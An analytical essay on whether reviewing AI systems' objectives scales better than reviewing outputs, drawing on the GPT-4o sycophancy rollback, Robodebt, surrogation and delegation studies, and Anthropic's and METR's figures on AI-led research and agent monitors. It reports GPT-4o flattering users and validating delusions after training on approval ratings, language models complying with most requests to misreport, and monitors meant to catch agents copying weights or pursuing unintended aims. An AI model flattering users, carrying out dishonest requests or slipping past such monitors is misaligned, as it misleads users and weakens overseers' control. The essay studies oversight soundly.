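An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Yet OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says that ChatGPT is meant to help people explore ideas and make decisions, with a default personality that is useful, supportive and respectful. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

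A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful evidence that something went wrong, but people can also prefer a response because it agrees with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and was less certain about other possible causes, such as the model's memory of past conversations.

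The update went through several kinds of review before launch. The automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests drew on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured the new model by the same ratings that its training had just started to reward. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well on them.

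Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company had to choose between the measurements and a few people's unease. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call.

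OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

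In its first account, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. In the second, published on 2 May, it described the testers' doubts and its decision to launch anyway. In both, the company was explaining its own decision, though it could easily have left out the admissions in the second.

OpenAI then announced changes to its launch reviews:

- Problems with behaviour, including personality and deception, could now block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good.
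- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the deployment process.
- Spot checks by experts would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.

Most of these changes improve output review. The one change to the specified objective is in the first account, where OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a quick thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy, because someone can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never disagrees.

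### Comparing the cases

| | Health-care algorithm | Robodebt | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Find patients with complex health needs | Recover welfare overpayments | Be useful, supportive and respectful |
| Specified objective | Predict next year's medical spending | Claim back what averaged income implied | Score well on a mix of rewards that now included thumbs ratings |
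| What people reviewed | Accuracy of cost predictions; individual patients | Individual debts, on appeal | Test results, user ratings, testers' impressions |
| Who noticed the fault | Outside researchers | Government lawyers, tribunal members, an academic | Expert testers, vaguely; then users |
| What it took to change the objective | A study and the maker's replication led to a trial of a new target | A court ruling and a class action | Public complaints and a return to the earlier version |

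In the first and third cases, an important check used much the same measure as the system. A cost model passed a test of cost prediction, and a model trained partly on users' approval won users' approval. Both results were to be expected whether or not the measure was good. In the Robodebt case, by contrast, the tribunal applied an outside standard, the law, and repeatedly found the fault. But either the findings had no route to the people who could change the rule, or those people were unwilling to act on them.

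The speed of correction probably depended partly on who could see the harm. ChatGPT's users could read the flattery, and OpenAI had an older version it could restore. A person with a false debt at least had a letter to dispute. But a sick patient whose score fell just below the cut-off had no way of knowing that a different target would have put her above it, and neither she nor her doctor could see anything to dispute.

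### What the cases can't settle

These cases were chosen because they are well-known failures, so they can't show how often output review misses a bad objective. An organisation that catches a bad objective at the design stage is rarely written up in *Science* or examined by a royal commission. The faults also look more obvious now than they did at the time, at least for the health-care algorithm, where cost was the industry's usual choice.

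The first case also shows that outputs can help people judge objectives. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault from the software's scores because they compared them with independent data on health, as the clinic would have to compare its phone log with hospital records. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, reports a method that can identify the less biased target in a similar dataset from only 1,024 patients' records. Somebody still has to list the candidate targets, and that study used the same three that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared.

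The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence for objective review than it first appears, because a simple output test for sycophancy might well have caught the problem. The Model Spec already contained the standard for such a test, so OpenAI needed to check the new reward signal against it, not rethink what ChatGPT was for. The health-care algorithm is therefore the clearest of the three cases, because its outputs met the accepted standard and the flaw was in the standard itself.

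No one successfully challenged any of these objectives before launch. OpenAI's testers raised doubts in time but couldn't say what was wrong. The legal advice of December 2014 came closest to a proper challenge. It was early, specific and, as the Federal Court's ruling later showed, right about the law. It came from inside the department, so lack of access wasn't the problem, but it wasn't binding. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every Cabinet minister who receives a new policy proposal should also receive any legal advice on whether the policy needs a change in the law.

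## Why do people stop questioning goals once a system does the work?

In the Robodebt case, several people questioned the objective and the department ignored them. In many workplaces, nobody questions the objective at all. Experiments suggest that people can lose sight of a goal, or change it without noticing, once a measure, a score or a machine comes between them and the work. But professionals in real jobs often attend less to a system's scores than you would expect from those experiments. Much of the research is also about whether people catch a system's wrong outputs, which they can do well without ever asking whether the system has the right target.

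### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A manager at the clinic may know that the phone line exists to help patients and still make every decision as though the goal were short calls. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, studied this kind of surrogation in two experiments that varied how managers were paid. Surrogation was most common when pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less common when it depended on several measures of the same aim.

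One explanation from psychology is that people facing a hard question often answer an easier one instead. For example, a manager may check how long calls last, which is shown on a screen, instead of asking whether the calls help patients. If this explanation is right, a manager whose bonus depends on both call length and repeat calls should find it harder to mistake either figure for the whole goal.

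A paper titled *Surrogation* reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers treat it as the goal itself, even when their pay didn't depend on it. This finding matters more for automated systems than the result about pay, because a system with a measurable target usually displays a running figure for how well it meets that target, whether or not anyone's bonus depends on it.

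*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Black, Kirwan and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. Black and colleagues scanned people's brains as they processed phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. More brain activity and longer response times went with less surrogation. They conclude that thinking harder can reduce surrogation, though people who already care about the aim may simply think about the aim for longer.

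Thinking about a goal may not be enough to keep people from losing sight of it. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), managers who helped choose a strategy were less likely to treat its measures as the strategy itself, but deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers. Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, but if the result holds at the clinic, an afternoon's discussion of what the phone line is for might achieve little unless the staff also had a say in the target.

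A more flexible measurement system can also reduce surrogation in some conditions. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes an experiment on product innovation that varied the system's flexibility and how fast the business environment changed. Flexibility reduced surrogation when the environment changed faster and when investing in one thing meant giving up another.

All of these experiments test whether people remember that a specified objective is only a stand-in for a stated purpose. They don't test whether people question the purpose itself, and they study how managers use performance measures, not what happens when a machine takes over the managers' work.

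### When a score changes the priorities

Governments give officials risk scores, assuming that better predictions will improve their decisions without changing their priorities. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested that assumption on 2,140 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Some considered whether courts should detain defendants before trial, and others considered applications for government home-improvement loans meant to help people on low incomes. In each setting, only some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, which was a percentage with no recommended decision.

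A score can change how risky people think a defendant is, or how much they mind the risk. Either could lead to more detentions, so comparing decisions made with and without the score would not show which had changed. Green and Chen couldn't ask each participant to estimate the risk before deciding, because the question would have made people think about risk. Instead, they had about a quarter of the participants only estimate risks while the rest only made decisions. They used the average estimate for each case as a proxy for what the decision-makers believed.

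| | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of the estimates (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Share detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

Seeing the score made people's estimates of loan applicants' default risk much lower and more accurate, yet they refused about as many applicants as before because they had become stricter about any given level of risk. People who saw no score refused an applicant with an estimated 30% risk of default 8.7% of the time, while people who saw one refused such an applicant 18.8% of the time. In Green and Chen's simulations, the refusal rate would have dropped from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only the estimates. With the added strictness, it was 23.2%.

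In the pretrial setting, the score made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. Each extra 10 points of estimated risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants became more lenient towards defendants with an estimated risk of 30% and harsher towards those at 60%. In the simulations, this shift reduced detentions overall and made decisions match later outcomes a little better, but widened the gap in detention rates between Black and White defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Some people would accept that trade-off, but Green and Chen object that it amounts to a change in public policy that nobody has debated.

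This is evidence about goals because people changed how they weighed avoiding risk against a defendant's liberty or an applicant's need. They did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, although they had just given risk more weight. Asking officials whether a tool has changed their priorities may therefore reveal very little.

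The participants were not judges or loan officers, they spent about 19 minutes on the task, and their decisions affected no real defendants or applicants. Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as lay people. That makes it more plausible that their result holds outside the laboratory, but doesn't establish it. Green and Chen don't know why the score had different effects in the two settings.

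### The cost of going against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a mathematical model of how advice could alter what people want as well as what they believe. Their main example is a judge who must jail or release a defendant. Write *a* for the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *b* for the cost of releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear. If the judge puts the probability of trouble at *p*, releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *b* and jailing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*. She does best to release when

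*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail or release, and she pays an extra personal cost *d* if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. A mistaken release against advice costs her *b* + *d*, and a mistaken jailing against advice costs her *a* + *d*. Her threshold for release becomes

- *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*) when the algorithm recommends jail
- (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *d*) when the algorithm recommends release

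With made-up values of *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *d* = 2, the judge's risk threshold for jailing a defendant is 25% without advice, about 17% if the algorithm recommends jail and 50% if it recommends release. She would release a defendant with a 20% risk if she had no advice but jail him if the algorithm recommended it. The 20% is her estimate *after* considering the advice, so the advice hasn't convinced her that he is dangerous. She jails him because releasing him by mistake would now be worse for her.

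McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why *d* might exist. The first is institutional, since a judge who overrules a warning may face an audit or a public outcry if the defendant offends. The second is loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In this case, the judge measures losses relative to the recommendation.

In the basic model, the judge and the algorithm's designers agree completely about *a* and *b*. If asked what matters in a bail decision, she would give the same answer as before she had the algorithm. That may be part of why Green and Chen's participants didn't report any change. The pretrial result also roughly matches the model's prediction, with more leniency at low risk and more harshness at high risk. The loans result fits less well, because people became stricter even about applicants who looked safe based on their score.

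In the model, if judges are reluctant to overrule a recommendation of jail, the designer should have the algorithm recommend it less often. The designer should also have the algorithm make no recommendation when it is least certain, so that the judge faces no penalty for using what she learned in the courtroom. Both changes could improve decisions, but neither would prompt anyone to ask whether *a* and *b* are the right costs. The model is also theoretical, and the size of *d* in a real court would have to be measured.

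### Setting a goal without spelling it out

Green and Chen's participants still made each decision themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who hand over the whole task. In their first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

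One group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. The others had to instruct a simple program to report for them, in one of three ways:

- People who wrote a rule for each number ("if the roll is 2, report...") gave honest instructions about 75% of the time.
- When people chose a set of example reports to train the program on, about half chose the honest set.
- The last group turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy.

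In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages were nearly the same among those who did. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have had about a 14% chance of choosing that setting, which is close to the 15%. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead.

Their explanation is that people who write a rule have to spell out the lie, while people who set a goal can profit from it without saying how. The people using the dial did choose a goal, but they could avoid looking at what it would require, which is different from failing to check outputs. The clinic's manager can similarly ask for shorter calls without ever having to write "discourage patients from asking a second question".

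Involving a machine doesn't by itself seem to make people care less. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than other people. In a fourth study, which used a tax declaration task, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

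The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. When a subordinate refuses, someone other than the employer is questioning the goal. An employer who gives the job to a compliant machine loses that check, possibly without intending to. Developers can restore some of it. Explicitly banning misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best across the four models, while general reminders about honesty were much less effective for three of them.

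### Missed errors and lost practice

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions too readily, is the best-known danger of relying on machines, and it concerns their outputs. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites mixed evidence on how well people catch errors. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, where they were most needed. But in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a child-welfare hotline, workers followed the algorithm less often when it displayed an incorrect score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

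Automation bias could still weaken the review of a system's objectives indirectly. People often start to question a target after seeing a run of strange outputs, and someone who has stopped noticing those outputs has fewer occasions to question it. But removing the bias wouldn't be enough. At the clinic, a perfectly alert reviewer would still have passed 98 of the 100 calls.

Lack of practice has a slower effect, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly in industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, so an operator who only watches gradually loses the ability to take over. Failures also tend to be unusual, so she needs more skill to handle them than she did to run the plant by hand.

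The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did *without* the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

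The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may miss more. The totals also mean doctors used the software in more than half of the later examinations. If they used it for particular kinds of patient, the patients they examined without it may have differed from those in the earlier period.

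A Norwegian trial then did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%, but after adjusting for which doctor did each examination, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before and after. The trial has its own weaknesses, since everyone went through the phases in the same order and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last one. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence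 interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss of skill is still possible, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely, as far as the two different measures can be compared.

Both studies measure how well people find polyps, which is the skill needed to review outputs. Nobody in either study had to ask whether finding more polyps was the right aim. Bainbridge's argument may still apply to goals, because doing the work is often how people learn what a target leaves out. The clinic's receptionist knows about repeat calls because she answers the phone. If the system answers every call, she will still be able to recognise a bad call, but she may never find out that the same people keep ringing back.

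### Professionals who keep their own priorities

Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for criminal sentencing in 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's judges, along with probation officers and staff of the commission that built the tool, and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". In its first analysis, the commission also found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

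This is good evidence that people don't automatically defer to an algorithm, but weaker evidence that the judges were questioning its goal. Even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked this tool. Pruss explains the judges' indifference by local customs about when to order a report on a defendant's background, by poor communication with judges, and by changes the commission had made after years of criticism. In its final form the tool displayed only the words "Additional Information" for defendants at either low or high risk, and "NA" for everybody else, so a judge couldn't tell from it which defendants were low risk and which were high risk.

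Pennsylvania's real review of the tool's objective took place before launch. Members of the public and outside groups sent the commission more than 100 statements, nearly all hostile. Some argued that arrests are a poor guide to crime and reflect racial profiling by police. In response, the commission changed the tool's target from rearrest to reconviction, but the commission, which had a legal duty to produce a tool, went ahead despite their deeper objections.

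Judges in Virginia came closer to disputing a system's aim. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that risk scores did influence sentences there, but that judges gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. Youth makes reoffending more likely, and many people also see it as a reason for mercy. The scores reflected only the risk of reoffending, and the judges apparently still cared about mercy.

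But keeping one's own priorities is not always good. Pruss notes that judges in Virginia also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, and that judges in Kentucky overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones.

Randomised studies in working institutions have also found that algorithmic scores have small effects on decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) examines a trial in which judges received a pretrial risk score for some cases. According to Lee and colleagues, the score had little overall impact on the judges' decisions. Their own experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The two models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths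 of the ranking, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

That result is reassuring about outputs, because officers didn't simply follow the score. It doesn't contradict Green and Chen, because every application in the experiment came with a score. Without a comparison group that had no scores, the experiment couldn't show whether having them changed what officers cared about. Scores could also matter only in some cases, which an average over all cases can hide. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

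### From scores to agents

Surrogation probably applies most directly to AI agents, since it seems to need only a measure, and agents' reports tend to be full of them (tests passed, tickets closed). The results on delegation are harder to apply. People usually instruct agents in ordinary language, which in the study by Köbis and colleagues led to about as much cheating as written rules did. But a one-line instruction such as "get our customer ratings up" may work more like the dial, because it specifies a result and leaves the method to the agent. The figures for how often machines comply come from models now several generations old. Newer ones may not refuse more, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to warnings.

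Green and Chen's result may or may not carry over to agents. Their participants weighed risk against other aims in each of 30 decisions. Someone who receives an agent's finished work may never do that weighing, because the agent has already made the trade-offs. Her priorities might then stay the same but have no influence on the result. Agents also set subgoals while pursuing the aim they were given, and none of these experiments tested whether people examine those subgoals.

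None of them tested the question directly, either. A researcher could randomly assign receptionists either to answer calls themselves or to supervise a system that answers them. She would give both groups the target of shorter calls and the same records of patients calling back, then count how many in each group object to the target. If fewer supervisors objected, that would show that handing over the work makes people less likely to question its goal. She would need to run the experiment for months to find out whether the effect grows as people get used to the system.

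## Does reviewing objectives scale better than reviewing outputs?

Reviewing objectives scales better than reviewing outputs as long as the objectives are few, change slowly and come from people. Suppose an organisation's systems produce a million outputs a day and one reviewer can check 200. Checking everything takes 5,000 reviewers. If the same systems have 40 specified objectives, and two people need two weeks to examine each one, a full review takes 800 person-days. A quarter has about 60 working days, so 13 or 14 people can review every objective each quarter. If output grows tenfold and the objectives stay the same, output review needs 50,000 people and objective review still needs 13 or 14.

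Correcting an objective also corrects every later output that depends on it, which no single appeal against a Robodebt bill could do.

The figure of 5,000 overstates the work output review requires, though, because hardly anyone needs to check everything. Ten reviewers who read a random sample of 2,000 outputs a day between them can estimate an error rate of 2% to within about 0.6 percentage points, and the estimate is just as precise if the total is ten million. Sampling is bad at catching single disasters. If ten of the day's million outputs are disastrous, the sample will contain one of them about every 50 days. But objective review won't find those ten either, unless they come from a fault in the objective. The arithmetic therefore gives reason to think objective review is feasible, but it doesn't justify giving up sampling.

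### When agents set subgoals

The count of 40 works for systems whose objectives somebody wrote down in advance. An agent also sets subgoals to reach the aim people gave it. Suppose the clinic replaces its phone system with an agent and tells it to cut callers' waiting time. The agent might decide to find out when the lines are busiest, shorten the recorded greeting, and send patients who call often to an online form. Nobody would object to the first two, but the third changes who the phone line is for. A patient with several illnesses and no computer would notice that change long before the manager did.

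Subgoals can quickly outnumber objectives. Suppose the million daily outputs come from 10,000 agent tasks, and each task has five subgoals, for a total of 50,000 subgoals a day. If the agent hands each subgoal to another agent, which sets five of its own, each task contains 5 + 25 = 30 subgoals and the daily total is 300,000. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 25,000 hours, or about 3,100 people working eight-hour days. With *b* subgoals at every level and *d* levels, a task contains *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ subgoals, so an extra level of delegation adds far more work than a few extra tasks.

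This is too gloomy, because most subgoals are things like "find the right file" and raise no question that the main goal didn't. If one in a hundred involves a real trade-off, 3,000 a day need attention, and about 31 people can manage that. But a person or program has to pick out those 3,000, and one looking for alarming words would pass over "Send frequent callers to the online form" because it sounds like routine efficiency. How well objective review scales therefore depends on how well the aims are filtered first, and reviewers would find it hard to spot the filter's mistakes from the cases it sends them.

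Timing also makes objectives hard to review. An agent can set a subgoal and finish with it in a few minutes, so a quarterly review would find it only in the records. During a long task, people also have to decide how often to check the agent's objectives.

These numbers are invented. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI have published some real figures on who decides what when people work with agents. The companies counted agents, actions and decisions, but not subgoals.

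### Who plans in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each one to the person or to Claude. It classed decisions about the task, the general approach or "what counts as done" as planning, and decisions about details such as the wording of the code or the files to edit as execution. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

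Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. The hopeful argument depends on roughly this division. The remaining 30% of planning is harder to interpret, because deciding "what counts as done" is very close to specifying an objective. If someone asks for a faster web page and Claude decides that two seconds is fast enough, Claude has set the target. The average doesn't show how many of Claude's planning decisions were of this kind. It also weights every decision equally, so "rebuild the billing system" counts the same as "start with the invoices".

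A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to around ten actions by Claude, sometimes over a hundred. People who left the planning to Claude also checked in less often. Claude took about 16 actions before the next instruction in turns where it made at least four-fifths of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 in turns where the person kept at least four-fifths of the execution decisions.

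Each instruction from users whom the model rated as experts at the task led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. The experts were probably right to delegate more, since their sessions went better. Sessions rated intermediate or higher reached what the study calls verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions. But verified success means there was evidence, such as passing tests, that the person got what they set out to get, so an expert who asked for the wrong thing and got it would still count as a success.

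An earlier Anthropic report tracked how long Claude Code runs and how often people let it act without asking for approval. Approvals are not a reliable measure of control over goals, because people may think hard about a goal before letting every action through automatically, or may approve each command by hand without ever considering the goal.

Two limits of the study matter here. It covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns, and Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use it leaves out is a substantial share of activity. A person may have settled the plan before such a run began, or nobody may have. If half of all planning decisions fell in those runs, and people made 30% of them, the overall figure would be 50% instead of 70%. (Both of those inputs are guesses.)

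The other limit is that a model did the rating. It agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, and when it classed a session as writing or changing code, automatic records showed code changes more than 90% of the time. The second check is little evidence of whether the model credited decisions to the right party. Anthropic adds that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer, so people may struggle to check even a measure of how much people decide.

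### How much research AI leads

AI companies also use agents to build their next models, so a badly chosen aim could carry over into systems that many people will use. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also published its own figures.

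For the first measurement it used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the levels that matter most:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Everything, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use | Nothing |

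By August 2026, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work, at AL3 or above for more than 90%, and at AL5 for none. Globaia, a website that redrew the company's charts, gives the monthly AL4 shares from March to August as 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%.

Claude rated 378 kinds of task using internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic found that these ratings matched its staff's exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. This makes Claude's ratings look fairly good, but it also suggests that people who do the work find the levels hard to tell apart, and the headline number depends entirely on the line between AL3 and AL4.

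Only AL5, by definition, takes the choice of goal away from people. At AL3, a person directs the work closely enough to see subgoals as they come up and object to them. At AL4, a person still writes the high-level prompt and supervises the task, but mostly sees how it turned out. So the rise from 1% to 26% probably means that people see and set fewer of the subgoals, even if they still choose every project.

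According to Globaia, Epoch AI's map of the work at leading AI companies divides it into 62 tasks. Choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power are at level 1, where AI helps people think and people decide. On the map, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching training runs and reviewing code. Epoch AI describes these ratings as best guesses meant to start a discussion. If they're roughly right, companies have automated a good deal of output review while leaving the choice of goals to people, as the hopeful argument recommends.

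### From a billion decisions to fifty transcripts

Agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform made more than a billion decisions in August, with around 30,000 agents at work at any one time. Reviewing all of those decisions would take about 160,000 people, each reading 200 a day.

Automatic monitors do most of the reviewing in place of people. One checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 a month. People review each blocked action within a week, according to Globaia. A second monitor reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. These go through further automatic review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

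Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagging rate at one or two transcripts per thousand. If that rate and the 100,000 refer to the same transcripts, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person reads about one in every one or two million because the second monitor flagged it.

Fifty is a small number, but if the monitors are good, those 50 could include nearly everything that matters. The published figures can't show whether the monitors are good, because a count of what a monitor stopped doesn't show what it missed. To find out, someone would have to plant known problems among the transcripts and count how many reached a person.

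The first monitor is designed to stop fast, irreversible harm, such as an agent copying a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. The second is designed to detect slower harms, including signs that a model is pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, so it partly addresses the fidelity question. Neither is designed to assess whether an experiment is worth running, and nothing suggests that either would flag an agent working diligently on a pointless or harmful project for its employer.

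The third measurement, of computing power, comes closer to the merit question. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research takes a lot of people's time and little computation. It also classed work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, which lowers the safety share. Still, a budget is good evidence of what an organisation actually pursues (its theory-in-use, in Argyris's term), and outsiders can ask whether 6% is the right share without reading transcripts.

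### What an outside evaluator could see

All of this is the company's own account. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff.

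METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes human researchers as still in control, but quotes METR as seeing signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

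This is better evidence than a company's description of itself, and it is consistent with Anthropic's claim that no area of its research runs without people. For reviewing objectives, though, the faster pace may matter more than who is in control. At twice the earlier speed, a quarterly review has to cover what used to be about six months of progress. Across METR's whole range, the figure is between four and nine months. A committee that still meets every quarter is therefore reviewing less often relative to the amount of progress. The measured pace is based on benchmark scores, so it is only a rough guide to how fast the goals themselves change.

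Outsiders also can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to check.

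That is a serious reason to keep methods secret, but it applies less obviously to how computing power is divided between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check that division too, and this was the part of the assessment that came closest to examining the purpose of the company's research. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusions.

Asking staff has not worked well either. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into them. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. If staff misjudge their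 own productivity, they may also misjudge how often they question what their work is for.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change at a second company. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a person worked. The company believes it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

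OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. To support this kind of claim, it sorted the text its agents produced by research phase, using Epoch AI's scheme, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Very little of that text was high-level planning.

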